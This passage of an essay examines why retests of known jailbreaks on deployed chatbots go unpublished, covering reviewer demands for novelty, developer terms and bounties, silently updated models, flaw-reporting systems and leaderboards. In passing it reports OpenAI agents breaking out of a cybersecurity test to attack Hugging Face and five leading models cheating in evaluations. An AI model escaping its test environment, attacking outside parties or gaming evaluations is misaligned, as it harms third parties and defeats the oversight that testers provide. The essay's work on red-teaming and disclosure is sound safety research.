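Reviewers for computer-security conferences, where retests might seem more welcome, also care about novelty. For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system* (2022), Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had reviewed for leading security conferences between 2015 and 2019 about how they evaluated papers.

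| What reviewers said they check | Reviewers, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Novelty | 19 |
| Correctness | 9 |
| Completeness of the evaluation | 7 |
| Quality of writing | 6 |
| Relevance to the conference | 4 |
| Practicality | 3 |
| Impact | 3 |

Fewer than half of the security reviewers mentioned correctness, but more may have cared about it, because the question was open-ended and some may have thought correctness too obvious to mention. The figure for novelty is broad, because Soneji and colleagues included reviewers who talked about progress over earlier work or about whether the problem was interesting. The researchers invited 70 reviewers at random from those who had served at least twice, and those who agreed to talk may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

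Still, no other answer was nearly as common. If security reviewers put this much weight on novelty and security conferences publish two attack papers for every defence paper, then a demand for novelty can't be what keeps attack papers out. It may help them, because finding an unknown weakness is an obvious way to be original. One reviewer counted a new attack, or anything else previously unknown, as novelty. Another did not expect papers to be the first in their area but wanted a new insight, from either a new problem or a new solution to an old one.

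A retest could meet some of these criteria. One reviewer said that novelty partly depends on "what are we learning from this", and readers would learn something from a student's finding that a popular chatbot has become much easier to jailbreak. But the reviewer also called novelty "definitely subjective", so the student couldn't count on every reviewer agreeing.

The interviewees were more specific about what would make them reject a paper, naming 52 warning signs compared with 16 things they looked for. The warning signs include "incremental papers", "trivial advancement" and "reinventing a known problem", any of which a reviewer could use against a retest. Another is a lack of real-world applicability, a criterion that would favour a retest of a product that many people use. Two reviewers told Soneji and colleagues that competition for places can lead people to look for reasons to reject.

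The interviews took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before chatbots became common products. Security reviewers now see far more papers about AI, and their views on what counts as new may have changed. Five of the 21 interviewees said they expect less from papers at less prestigious conferences, sometimes including less novelty. A student with a sound but unsurprising retest may therefore have a better chance of publishing it there, though she would get less credit for it.

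Chance also affects which reports get published. Six of the reviewers complained that decisions on middling papers are close to random, and some said that authors exploit this by resubmitting a paper almost unchanged until it is accepted. That works only while the paper stays relevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new attack and a retest each have a 25% chance of acceptance per submission, regardless of earlier decisions. If the attack can be submitted up to three times, it has a 58% chance of being published. If the developer replaces the chatbot after the first rejection, the retest can be submitted only once and has a 25% chance. The attack would be more than twice as likely to be published, even though reviewers treated both papers the same way.

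Security conferences have reduced this disadvantage by adding deadlines. Soneji and colleagues found that the leading conferences had begun to accept submissions two to four times a year, so an author whose retest is ready just after one deadline has a shorter wait for the next.

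## Obstacles to reporting on deployed models apart from peer review

A student who wants to try known jailbreaks on a new chatbot may find that the developer's rules forbid the test, or that nobody at the company is willing to receive the results. Such obstacles could keep retests from being published even if every reviewer welcomed them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe the main developers' rules on disclosing jailbreaks. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and has reported them to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and others. They want developers to pay for reports of jailbreaks and let the finders take public credit. The developers' own pages support the paper's main claims about OpenAI and Anthropic, but its claims about Google, Meta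 and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have less independent support.

### Rules against testing

Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot has to accept the developer's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta prohibited jailbreaking in these terms. A company could respond to a violation by closing the user's account without explanation or by taking legal action.

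Longpre and his colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. Suspended users could lose hundreds of dollars in fees and had trouble opening new accounts because the companies blocked their credit cards and email addresses.

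These rules don't stop everyone. OpenAI was often lax about enforcing them, and Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, who helped write the paper, had published a well-known automated jailbreak a few months earlier. But the evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had gone ahead with such research, so nobody knows how many others gave up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that asking a chatbot for harmful answers still violated developers' policies in August 2026.

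The rules probably discourage retests more than new methods. A student inventing an attack can develop it on a model such as Meta's Llama, which she can download and run on her own computer, so she has no account to lose. Longpre and his colleagues give this as a reason for Llama's popularity in such research. A student who wants to know how a particular company's chatbot behaves has to test that chatbot, and she may lose an account that she needs for her other research, all for a paper that would earn her less credit than a new attack.

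If reviewers stopped asking for novelty, reports on deployed models would earn more credit and more students might take the risk of writing them, but the rules governing this work would stay the same.

### Nowhere to send the result

NeurIPS tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, but a developer may have no procedure for jailbreaks. In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

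| Programme | Jailbreaks it covers | Top reward | Confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal ones that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal ones that defeat its biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Ones that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | None | No |

A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The details of the two biology programmes come from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI (2026). Both companies choose participants from applicants. Anthropic confirms that it runs the cybersecurity programme, but the terms in the table come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

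A typical retest would not fit any of these programmes. A student who finds that 40 of 100 published jailbreaks work on a chatbot has measured how often its safeguards fail, but she may not have a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also has a broader safety bounty, but it excludes jailbreaks that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. However, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, found that Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, though it sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the options inside Google's chatbot, they found a thumbs-down button and a form for illegal content, neither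 of which let them explain how a jailbreak worked.

SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of extremely dangerous answers, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that developers may prefer not to acknowledge such reports, because a record that they knew about a risk could help someone sue them. An understaffed safety team would also explain the lack of a further reply.

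Researchers may not know that reporting channels exist. Many of those who spoke to Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues had never heard of the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anonymous reporting might reassure researchers who are worried about their accounts, but only three of the 12 systems allow it.

The lack of a channel for reporting to developers would also remain if reviewers stopped asking for novelty, but it doesn't explain well why retests are missing. A student can publish without hearing from the developer, and if her jailbreaks are already public, she gives attackers little they couldn't find themselves. It is a bigger problem for someone with a dangerous new attack.

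### Agreements not to publish

Researchers who join a bounty programme get permission to test and may get paid. Anthropic also gives them free access to a model with the same safeguards as its latest product. In return, they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, an earlier round of its biology bounty, placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a confidentiality agreement.

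These agreements also cover favorable results. A participant who tries a hundred published jailbreaks and finds that they all fail still needs permission to publish that result.

Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account, differently. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it supports researchers' right to publish such flaws, asks only to agree on the timing, and leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies.

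Biology warrants more caution because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can block it may help someone trying to make a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to agreements that never expire. They would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay. They also want researchers to be free to warn governments and other developers whose models have the same weakness.

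AI companies' bounties for jailbreaks also reward novelty. Anthropic pays for each "novel" universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first to pass its GPT-5.5 challenge. A company has little reason to pay twice for the same information, but the effect is much like that of the priority rule, which credits the first person to report a finding. Conference reviewers don't set the terms of these bounties, so changing review standards would not affect them.

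Confidentiality agreements are more likely to prevent publication of serious new attacks than of retests. A student who only wants to publish a retest can avoid the agreement by not joining the programme that requires it, but she would then have to test the chatbot under its ordinary terms.

### Developers grade their own flaws

A developer that runs a bounty usually decides how serious each report is. Anthropic awards money according to an internal rubric and at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI may choose to give smaller awards for partial successes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an interest in playing down flaws, because developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing. They also report that developers dispute severity even with FAR.AI, which has contacts at many of these companies. Researchers have an interest in playing up flaws, since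 more serious ones bring them more money and attention.

An independent grade would help someone trying to publish a retest, because she could admit that her jailbreaks were old and still show reviewers that the result mattered.

After the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on it. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and combines scores on four questions:

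- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score on the last question, so being well known makes it more serious if it works on a new chatbot. A conference reviewer might count the same fact against a paper.

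The first question can override the others, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets an overall grade of 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell before other tools could would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, an old jailbreak could become more serious when it works on a more capable model, which is a reason to retest it.

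The scale is a draft and covers only cybersecurity. If reviewers cared less about novelty, they would probably pay more attention to how serious a flaw was. Developers' control over grading could then matter more.

### Chatbots that change without notice

Even with permission to test and freedom to publish, the student may find it hard to say exactly what she measured. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain why in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) by comparing chatbots with the image classifiers that researchers attacked in earlier work.

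In a typical attack on an image classifier, researchers could change each pixel only slightly, and they succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. These rules made attacks easy to compare. Someone attacking a chatbot can type anything, and researchers have no formal definition of a harmful answer. People also have trouble judging whether an answer is harmful, since most couldn't tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

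Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a jailbreak worked. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. Suppose one student reports in March that 40 of 100 jailbreaks worked on a chatbot, and another reports in September that only 20 did. If the first student's judge counted every non-refusal and the second's counted only harmful answers, the chatbot may not have changed.

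A company may change a deployed model without telling anyone. Rando and his colleagues point out that developers often patch a model against a particular attack soon after researchers report it. This protects users but makes attacks difficult to compare. If one attack succeeds 60% of the time in March and another succeeds 50% of the time in April, the second may have faced a better-defended model. Someone who repeats the March attack in April and fails cannot easily tell whether the developer has blocked it or the original researchers exaggerated. With a downloaded model, she could repeat the test on the same version.

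Outsiders also can't see which part of a closed system stopped a jailbreak. The model may have refused to answer, or a separate filter may have blocked the request or the reply. This makes it harder to explain why some safeguards failed and others held, and therefore harder to meet a demand for novelty.

Without that demand, reviewers could still object that nobody can reproduce her result. She could partly answer this objection by recording the date and settings and publishing the chatbot's answers where that is safe. Other people could then check how she scored the answers, even if the chatbot had changed.

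Rando and colleagues suggest that authors say whether they are studying real-world security or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge them accordingly. For a paper about real-world security, they think an attack can be worth demonstrating even if nobody can precisely measure the harm, as long as the potential harm is clear and immediate. A retest of a hospital's chatbot might qualify. For a paper meant to advance scientific understanding, they recommend smaller problems with exact definitions, so a test of a commercial chatbot would usually be a poor choice.

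### Whether a jailbreak can be fixed

Developers have argued that the procedures for ordinary software flaws don't suit jailbreaks. In 2024, OpenAI wrote in its bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd that problems with model safety are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Researchers had to report them through a separate form, without a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as similarly saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

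A developer can block the jailbreaks it knows about without fixing the weakness that made them possible, as Rando argued in his essay on jailbreak papers. Researchers usually give a developer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google and OpenAI could respond to Carlini's model-stealing attack by changing their services, but if a jailbreak still works after 90 days, the researcher has to choose between publishing something attackers can use and waiting indefinitely.

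This is less of a problem for retests. The student can report that 40 of 100 published jailbreaks worked without saying which ones, and give the details only to the developer.

### Credit for finding an old kind of flaw

Software security has ways to recognise useful findings that are not scientifically new. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has accepted reports of flaws and helped companies respond to them. It can contact all the companies whose products share a flaw, agree with them on how long to keep it secret while they fix it, and then publish an advisory.

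The flaw can also receive a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue that everyone can use to refer to it. Advisories often name the person who found the flaw, and a company with a bounty programme may pay her. To get this recognition, she has to show that a particular product has a flaw, but neither the type of flaw nor the method of finding it has to be new.

Rando observed that security researchers did not keep writing papers about buffer overflows. This may be because someone who found another one could report it, see it in an advisory and put it on her CV. Researchers who test chatbots have had few similar ways to get credit, so some may be writing papers about findings that would fit better in an advisory.

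### What AI researchers have borrowed

Longpre, Kapoor and their colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers adopt safe harbours, another practice from software security. A developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would also promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to offer a transparent appeal. Universities or other independent organisations could help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics.

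Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security research, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to some model safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. A company's safe harbour could not protect researchers from criminal charges, which they could face if they got an image generator to produce illegal pictures.

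At a workshop later in 2024, participants called for standard reports of AI flaws and better ways to share them, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. That work led to FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that researchers released in July 2026. A reporter fills in one form, which has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and chooses which developers, databases and coordinators receive it. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts can look for the same flaw in other companies' products and issue CVE identifiers.

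The form could also help with silent changes. In most of the 12 systems in the survey, the reporter either gives only the model's name or describes the model in her own words. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and their colleagues that they also need to know the version and how the user reached the model, since the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. A later tester would need those details too.

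*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Its developers consulted 49 experts and asked security researchers to try early versions, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. ICML accepted their paper about the system, but an individual flaw report would be a very different kind of contribution.

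Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would grade every report by the same public standard and tell all the affected developers at once. After a limited period of secrecy, it would pay the researcher from a fund provided by the developers and help her publish under her name. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people had found in each model and how long the developer took to fix them.

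These statistics could mislead if the clearinghouse recorded only successful jailbreaks. If testers report ten jailbreaks for one chatbot and two for another, the second may be safer, or fewer people may have tested it. The clearinghouse could tell the difference if it also collected reports of tests in which the safeguards held, but the proposal includes no reward for those.

A clearinghouse could give professional testers most of what they need. It would help doctoral students less, at least at first, because universities and employers in machine learning are used to counting conference papers. An advisory crediting a student would help her career only if those institutions began to count advisories too.

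## Effects on which safety results are produced and noticed

If conference reviewers undervalue retests and developers' rules discourage them, researchers will probably do fewer, and the public will probably know less about the chatbots it uses. Researchers have measured parts of this process, such as how many papers deal with AI in medicine or finance, and have argued for other parts from experience, but nobody has measured all of it. Any estimate of how many more retests researchers would otherwise do would be a guess.

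### A decade of broken defences

Research on defences provides the clearest record of wasted effort. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note that other researchers have broken more than 50 defences from leading machine-learning venues, many of them with attack methods that already existed when the defences were published. Schwinn and his colleagues blame researchers who tried to raise benchmark scores without testing their defences rigorously. The failures are documented, but this explanation is an argument, and it concerns poor testing more than novelty. Pressure to present new defences may contribute to poor testing by leaving researchers less time to test each one.

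Schwinn and his colleagues fear that researchers are repeating this cycle with language models, and that fewer of the mistakes will be noticed. Language models cost much more to run than the image classifiers in earlier studies. Automated attacks also work less well on them, so breaking a defence takes more human effort. Many researchers may therefore lack "the resources or incentive" to test other people's defences.

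Later evidence is mixed. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its latest defences without finding a universal jailbreak, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. A month later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a stronger attack method. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

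In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Gleave of FAR.AI said that he had worked on robustness for a decade and had long expected attackers to keep the advantage. He now thinks defenders have the advantage when someone wants a chatbot's detailed help with a harmful task over many messages.

The improvement seems to have come mainly from companies' engineering. Xander Davies of UK AISI reported that some models took seven hours to jailbreak, up from ten minutes six months earlier, and he credited investment in safeguards (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk). If he is right, academic reviewers had little influence on these defences. Schwinn's worry could still apply to the defences in academic papers, and a new count of how many of those have failed would show whether the cycle continues.

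Like Rando in an essay on jailbreak papers, Schwinn and his colleagues want fewer papers that compete for the best attack on the newest proprietary model. They would prefer academics to work on models that anyone can download, rather than test more products, and to choose goals simple enough to measure. For example, a company could train a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a particular hidden phrase. Researchers would know that a successful attack exists, and nobody could dispute whether they had found one.

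A student who followed this advice would put the hospital's chatbot aside, and a reviewer who turned down her retest might be steering her towards research that others can build on. But Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified problems can give false confidence. In most leading models, people have found simple weaknesses that automated attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues also suggest that developers give researchers access to unchanging versions of their models for a guaranteed period. Other people could then repeat a retest of a commercial product.

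### Who needs a robust model

Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) described gaps between academic work on attacks and the problems that attackers and companies face in practice. They urged researchers to consider what an attack costs the attacker. A fraudster who can fool a bank's filter cheaply has no reason to use an expensive attack, even one that would impress researchers.

In the 2025 conference paper *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most businesses have no immediate need for robust models. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. A company can often protect itself more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

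They support this with a formula that compares the expected losses from an ordinary model and a robust one. Rearranging it gives a simple rule. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice if

*z* < *c* × *p* × *A* / (1 − *p* + *c* × *p*)

Here *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, and *z* is the accuracy the company gives up by choosing the robust model. *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *c* is the cost of an error on an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model makes mistakes no more often on attacks than on other inputs.

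In Raff and his colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors cost the same. The robust model then has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. That threshold falls to about 86% if an error on an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, and to about 47% if it costs a hundred times as much. Raff and colleagues accept that robustness can be worthwhile when errors on attacks cost this much.

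In a survey of 28 companies, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. The others may have weighed the risk of attack and found it small, or they may never have thought about it, since most people who build machine-learning systems know little about such attacks.

The paper is a good argument against assuming that the world needs more robust models, but a weaker argument against the value of retests. To use the formula sensibly, a company needs some idea of how effective known attacks are against its model, and a retest would provide that. The formula also counts only the company's own losses. If a jailbroken chatbot helps someone shut down a power station, most of the harm falls on people who never chose the chatbot.

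### Few papers about AI in use

The best measurements of what researchers neglect come from Strauss, Moure and colleagues' *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. They then searched the titles and abstracts for words related to eight sensitive areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright.

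These areas accounted for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and his colleagues counted 62 papers that mentioned medical settings, after dividing papers with authors from several institutions among those institutions. Only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability, or roughly 16 papers from eleven major institutions in just over five years. The database contained only four papers on moderation and filtering, although many deployed chatbots depend on filters to block harmful requests.

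A keyword search will miss some relevant papers, and this one did not include "jailbreak", so these figures are not a count of retests. They do suggest that the leading institutions rarely study the settings where a retest would be most useful.

Strauss and his colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to publicise problems with their own products, that outsiders cannot see how people use those products, and that researchers worried about human extinction have drawn attention towards future models. None of their explanations involves peer review. The first is convincing for companies but not for universities, which don't sell chatbots and whose share of such papers was hardly higher. Lack of access or reviewers' demand for novelty could explain the universities' low share, but the paper counts are not enough to separate the two effects.

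### Testing four models with known techniques

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a study much like the retests that students have little reason to write. FAR.AI ran the same attacks, mostly combinations of public techniques, on four leading proprietary models to see whether anyone could get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Known techniques defeated the safeguards of two models and failed against the other two.

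These results are useful to anyone choosing between the four products or deciding which developer to press for improvements. They are also more informative than a single score, because the two models that withstood the attacks show that better safeguards were feasible. FAR.AI calls its results a minimum standard and does not certify any model as secure. It left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so a determined expert might have more success.

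*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that developers had "until now" described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Gleave made the stronger claim in the interview that there had "never been a systematic evaluation of those safeguards".

Several sources compare how well different models resist attacks. The 7 May edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) scored models from several developers. CalypsoAI, a security company, describes the leaderboard's main score as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to common jailbreaks and similar attacks. Davies had compared the safeguards of leading models in a talk the previous December, and academics had published jailbreak benchmarks by 2024. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares 15 models and refers readers to a leaderboard that covers more.

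FAR.AI's claim to be first is easier to defend if it is narrowed. FAR.AI concentrated on the most dangerous uses, estimated what a successful attack would cost to find, and published a standard that it wants every developer to meet. Earlier comparisons may not have combined all three. Still, FAR.AI introduced a project built mostly on known techniques as the first of its kind, which suggests a pressure to claim novelty.

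As the earlier leaderboards show, companies that sell AI security were already doing this work, because a ranking attracts customers whether or not a reviewer would call it original. Comparisons by people with nothing to sell seem to have been scarce. A lack of academic credit may be one reason, but cost could have deterred a university group just as well, since FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models and listed 15 authors on its technical report.

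### Where important findings appeared in 2026

Some of the year's most consequential safety findings became known without a conference paper. In June, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing it from all public use. It was still unavailable when CNAS published its account on 26 June.

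In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, as Gleave emphasised in the interview. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

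UK AISI reported on 21 July that all five leading models it had evaluated cheated. By 26 July the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had published an analysis for its members, *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).

| Finding | Who did the work | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Researchers at Amazon and other companies | Reports to US officials |
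| Another jailbreak of Fable 5, found within hours | UK AISI | Anthropic's model card |
| How the agents attacked Hugging Face | METR | METR's own report |
| Cheating by five leading models | UK AISI | UK AISI's own report |
| Uneven safeguards in four models | FAR.AI | A website and a technical report |

A model card, or system card, is a developer's description of a model and the tests run on it. When an outside body runs one of those tests, its finding can reach the public in the developer's words, in a document that also introduces a new product.

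These cases are well known because they had large effects, so they don't show what share of important findings bypass peer review. They also don't show that researchers avoided conferences because reviewers would have called the work unoriginal. The Hugging Face attack was new by almost any definition. METR had a better reason not to wait for a conference, because other companies needed to know quickly what had gone wrong.

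### Who checks a finding that skips review

In the Fable 5 case, the government acted before anyone outside could check the evidence. Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". Officials said the report came from a highly credible partner. If the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic claimed, a widely used product went offline for very little. If it was serious, people needed to know the extent of the risk.

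A quick replication might have settled the matter, but conference review would have been far too slow. CNAS recommends that the US National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation set up a permanent process for reported jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each attack, try variations and test other companies' models before judging how severe it was. Their staff would be paid to replicate other people's findings, so they would not need academic credit for doing it.

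*Reproducibility*, a workshop paper by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), argues more broadly that unreliable research leaves policymakers with poor evidence about AI. It draws a comparison with a 2010 economics paper which claimed that growth slows by about two percentage points a year once a country's foreign debt reaches 60% of its national income. Politicians used that paper to defend spending cuts. Other economists who tried to replicate it found missing data, calculation errors and no consistent relationship between debt and growth.

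The comparison is only an analogy, because the workshop paper doesn't measure how unreliable results have affected AI policy. The analogy also suggests that publication alone is a poor safeguard, since the economics paper appeared in a leading journal and its errors came to light only when somebody tried to repeat the work. The workshop paper's remedies, such as registering predictions before an experiment and reporting negative results, could improve a government report as much as a conference paper.

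Machine-learning reviewers rarely repeat experiments, so a finding published without peer review misses less checking than it may seem to. But reviewers can still insist that authors explain how they got their numbers. In one edition of F5's leaderboard, a small OpenAI model's score fell from 91.49 to 74.73. A reviewer would probably ask whether the model had become easier to attack or the test had become harder, which a customer cannot tell from the two scores alone.

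FAR.AI's scoring shows that careful measurement doesn't depend on reviewers. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as successful only if the answers complied with the request, were relevant to the attacker's goal and covered specific points on a checklist. Gleave thinks many academic papers exaggerate their success rates by using cruder methods, such as counting any reply that begins by agreeing to help. He has an interest in promoting his own organisation's approach, but Rando and his colleagues had made a similar complaint about academic work the year before.

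### Finding the work later, and getting credit for it

Findings published on company websites are easier to miss than papers in conference proceedings. Strauss and his colleagues found that OpenAlex, a large open database of research, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected them from the company's website. Even then, their dataset seems to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. It includes only an earlier version from OpenAI's website, with no citation count.

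Leaderboards can also make it hard to track changes over time, because their owners update them. FAR.AI intends to add new models and make its standard stricter as attacks improve. Customers need the current ranking, but a researcher studying in 2028 how safeguards have changed will need the old results and the exact attacks used to produce them. FAR.AI has given its standard a version number, which should help if it keeps each version online.

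The loss of academic credit is harder to judge. Papers on generative AI from the five companies in Strauss's study averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers, and Anthropic's averaged 131. Many of the companies' papers went through peer review, and some introduced famous models, so these averages do not show how often researchers cite unreviewed work. But given these averages, researchers are unlikely to ignore a result just because a company published it on its own website.

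FAR.AI's technical report is a more direct example. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a preprint about collecting evidence for European AI regulation, cites the report and gives 14 September as the access date, less than seven weeks after the leaderboard appeared. A well-known organisation can evidently be cited without publishing at a conference. A doctoral student who put the same results on her own website would be less likely to be noticed. Researchers without an established reputation probably lose the most when findings bypass peer review, because they rely on the conference's reputation.

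### The case for dividing the work

Conferences may not need to change, because government institutes and non-profits can test products routinely while academics look for general explanations of why models fail. Schwinn and his colleagues favour a similar division of work. They think universities are good at exploring basic ideas in controlled conditions, and companies at applying the most promising ones on a large scale.

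Specialised testers can publish within weeks and do not need to make each result sound original. Developers also give some of them access that an academic with an ordinary account could not get. UK AISI, for example, tested Fable 5 early enough for its results to appear in the model card.

Routine testing can produce original findings that don't need a conference to become public. Davies's team had tested many models, so he could report in his talk that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it resisted jailbreaks. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses the institute's own tests to show how quickly models are improving. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour, and by the time of the report they completed more than 40%.

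Academic and other researchers are also less separate than the argument implies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about how outsiders could rigorously assess AI companies' safety and security. Its contributors come from more than two dozen organisations, including Stanford, Oxford, METR and UL Solutions, a company known for testing the safety of consumer products.

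But professional testers are not always independent of the companies they test. Gleave sits on METR's board, according to his AI Frontiers profile, and FAR.AI does testing for OpenAI, whose model was one of the two that withstood its attacks. There is no sign that these ties affected the result, and the other successful model came from a competitor, Anthropic. Still, a ranking is more convincing if someone without such ties has reproduced it. Schwinn and his colleagues argue that academics are well placed to do this because they have no product to defend. But an academic who hopes to work for one of these companies may feel some of the same pressure.

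Professional testers also focus on a few leading models and the most catastrophic kinds of misuse. This is sensible for a small organisation, but it leaves out most of the products people use. Strauss and colleagues note that the safeguards in a developer's own chatbot may be missing from other companies' products built on the same model. They found little or no published research on how widely these companies add their own safeguards, or how well those safeguards work.

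A hospital's chatbot could easily fall into this gap. It isn't dangerous enough to interest a national security agency, and a test of it might look too routine for a university researcher who needs to publish. The hospital could pay for the test itself, but it would then have a reason to keep a bad result private, which would leave other hospitals using the same product unaware of the problem.

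## What happens when venues change their rules

If reviewers' demand for novelty keeps replications and retests out of print, a venue that stops requiring novelty should receive more of them. Several machine-learning venues have relaxed the demand in different ways. Their experience is only rough evidence, because the field was growing quickly at the same time and authors may have sent these venues papers they would have written anyway.

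### A journal that doesn't ask for novelty

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. A paper can meet both criteria without being original. The journal also invites replications and gives successful ones a "reproducibility certification".

Researchers do send replications to TMLR. ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025* lists 1,432 papers, some with titles that begin with "[Re]", the usual mark of a replication. One repeats a study of whether groups of AI agents learn to cooperate. In its digest for 10 May, TMLR (2026) announced a certification for a paper that revisits a single defence meant to stop people from using image generators to alter photographs of someone's face. Papers like this seemed the hardest to publish at a leading conference.

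Reviewers can be unenthusiastic even when they aren't supposed to ask for novelty. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Andreas Kirsch chose TMLR over a conference because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, but he still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers before the journal accepted his paper. A reviewer who can't object that a paper is unoriginal can still doubt that anyone would be interested in it, and both objections may come from the same reaction.

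### The track for datasets and evaluations

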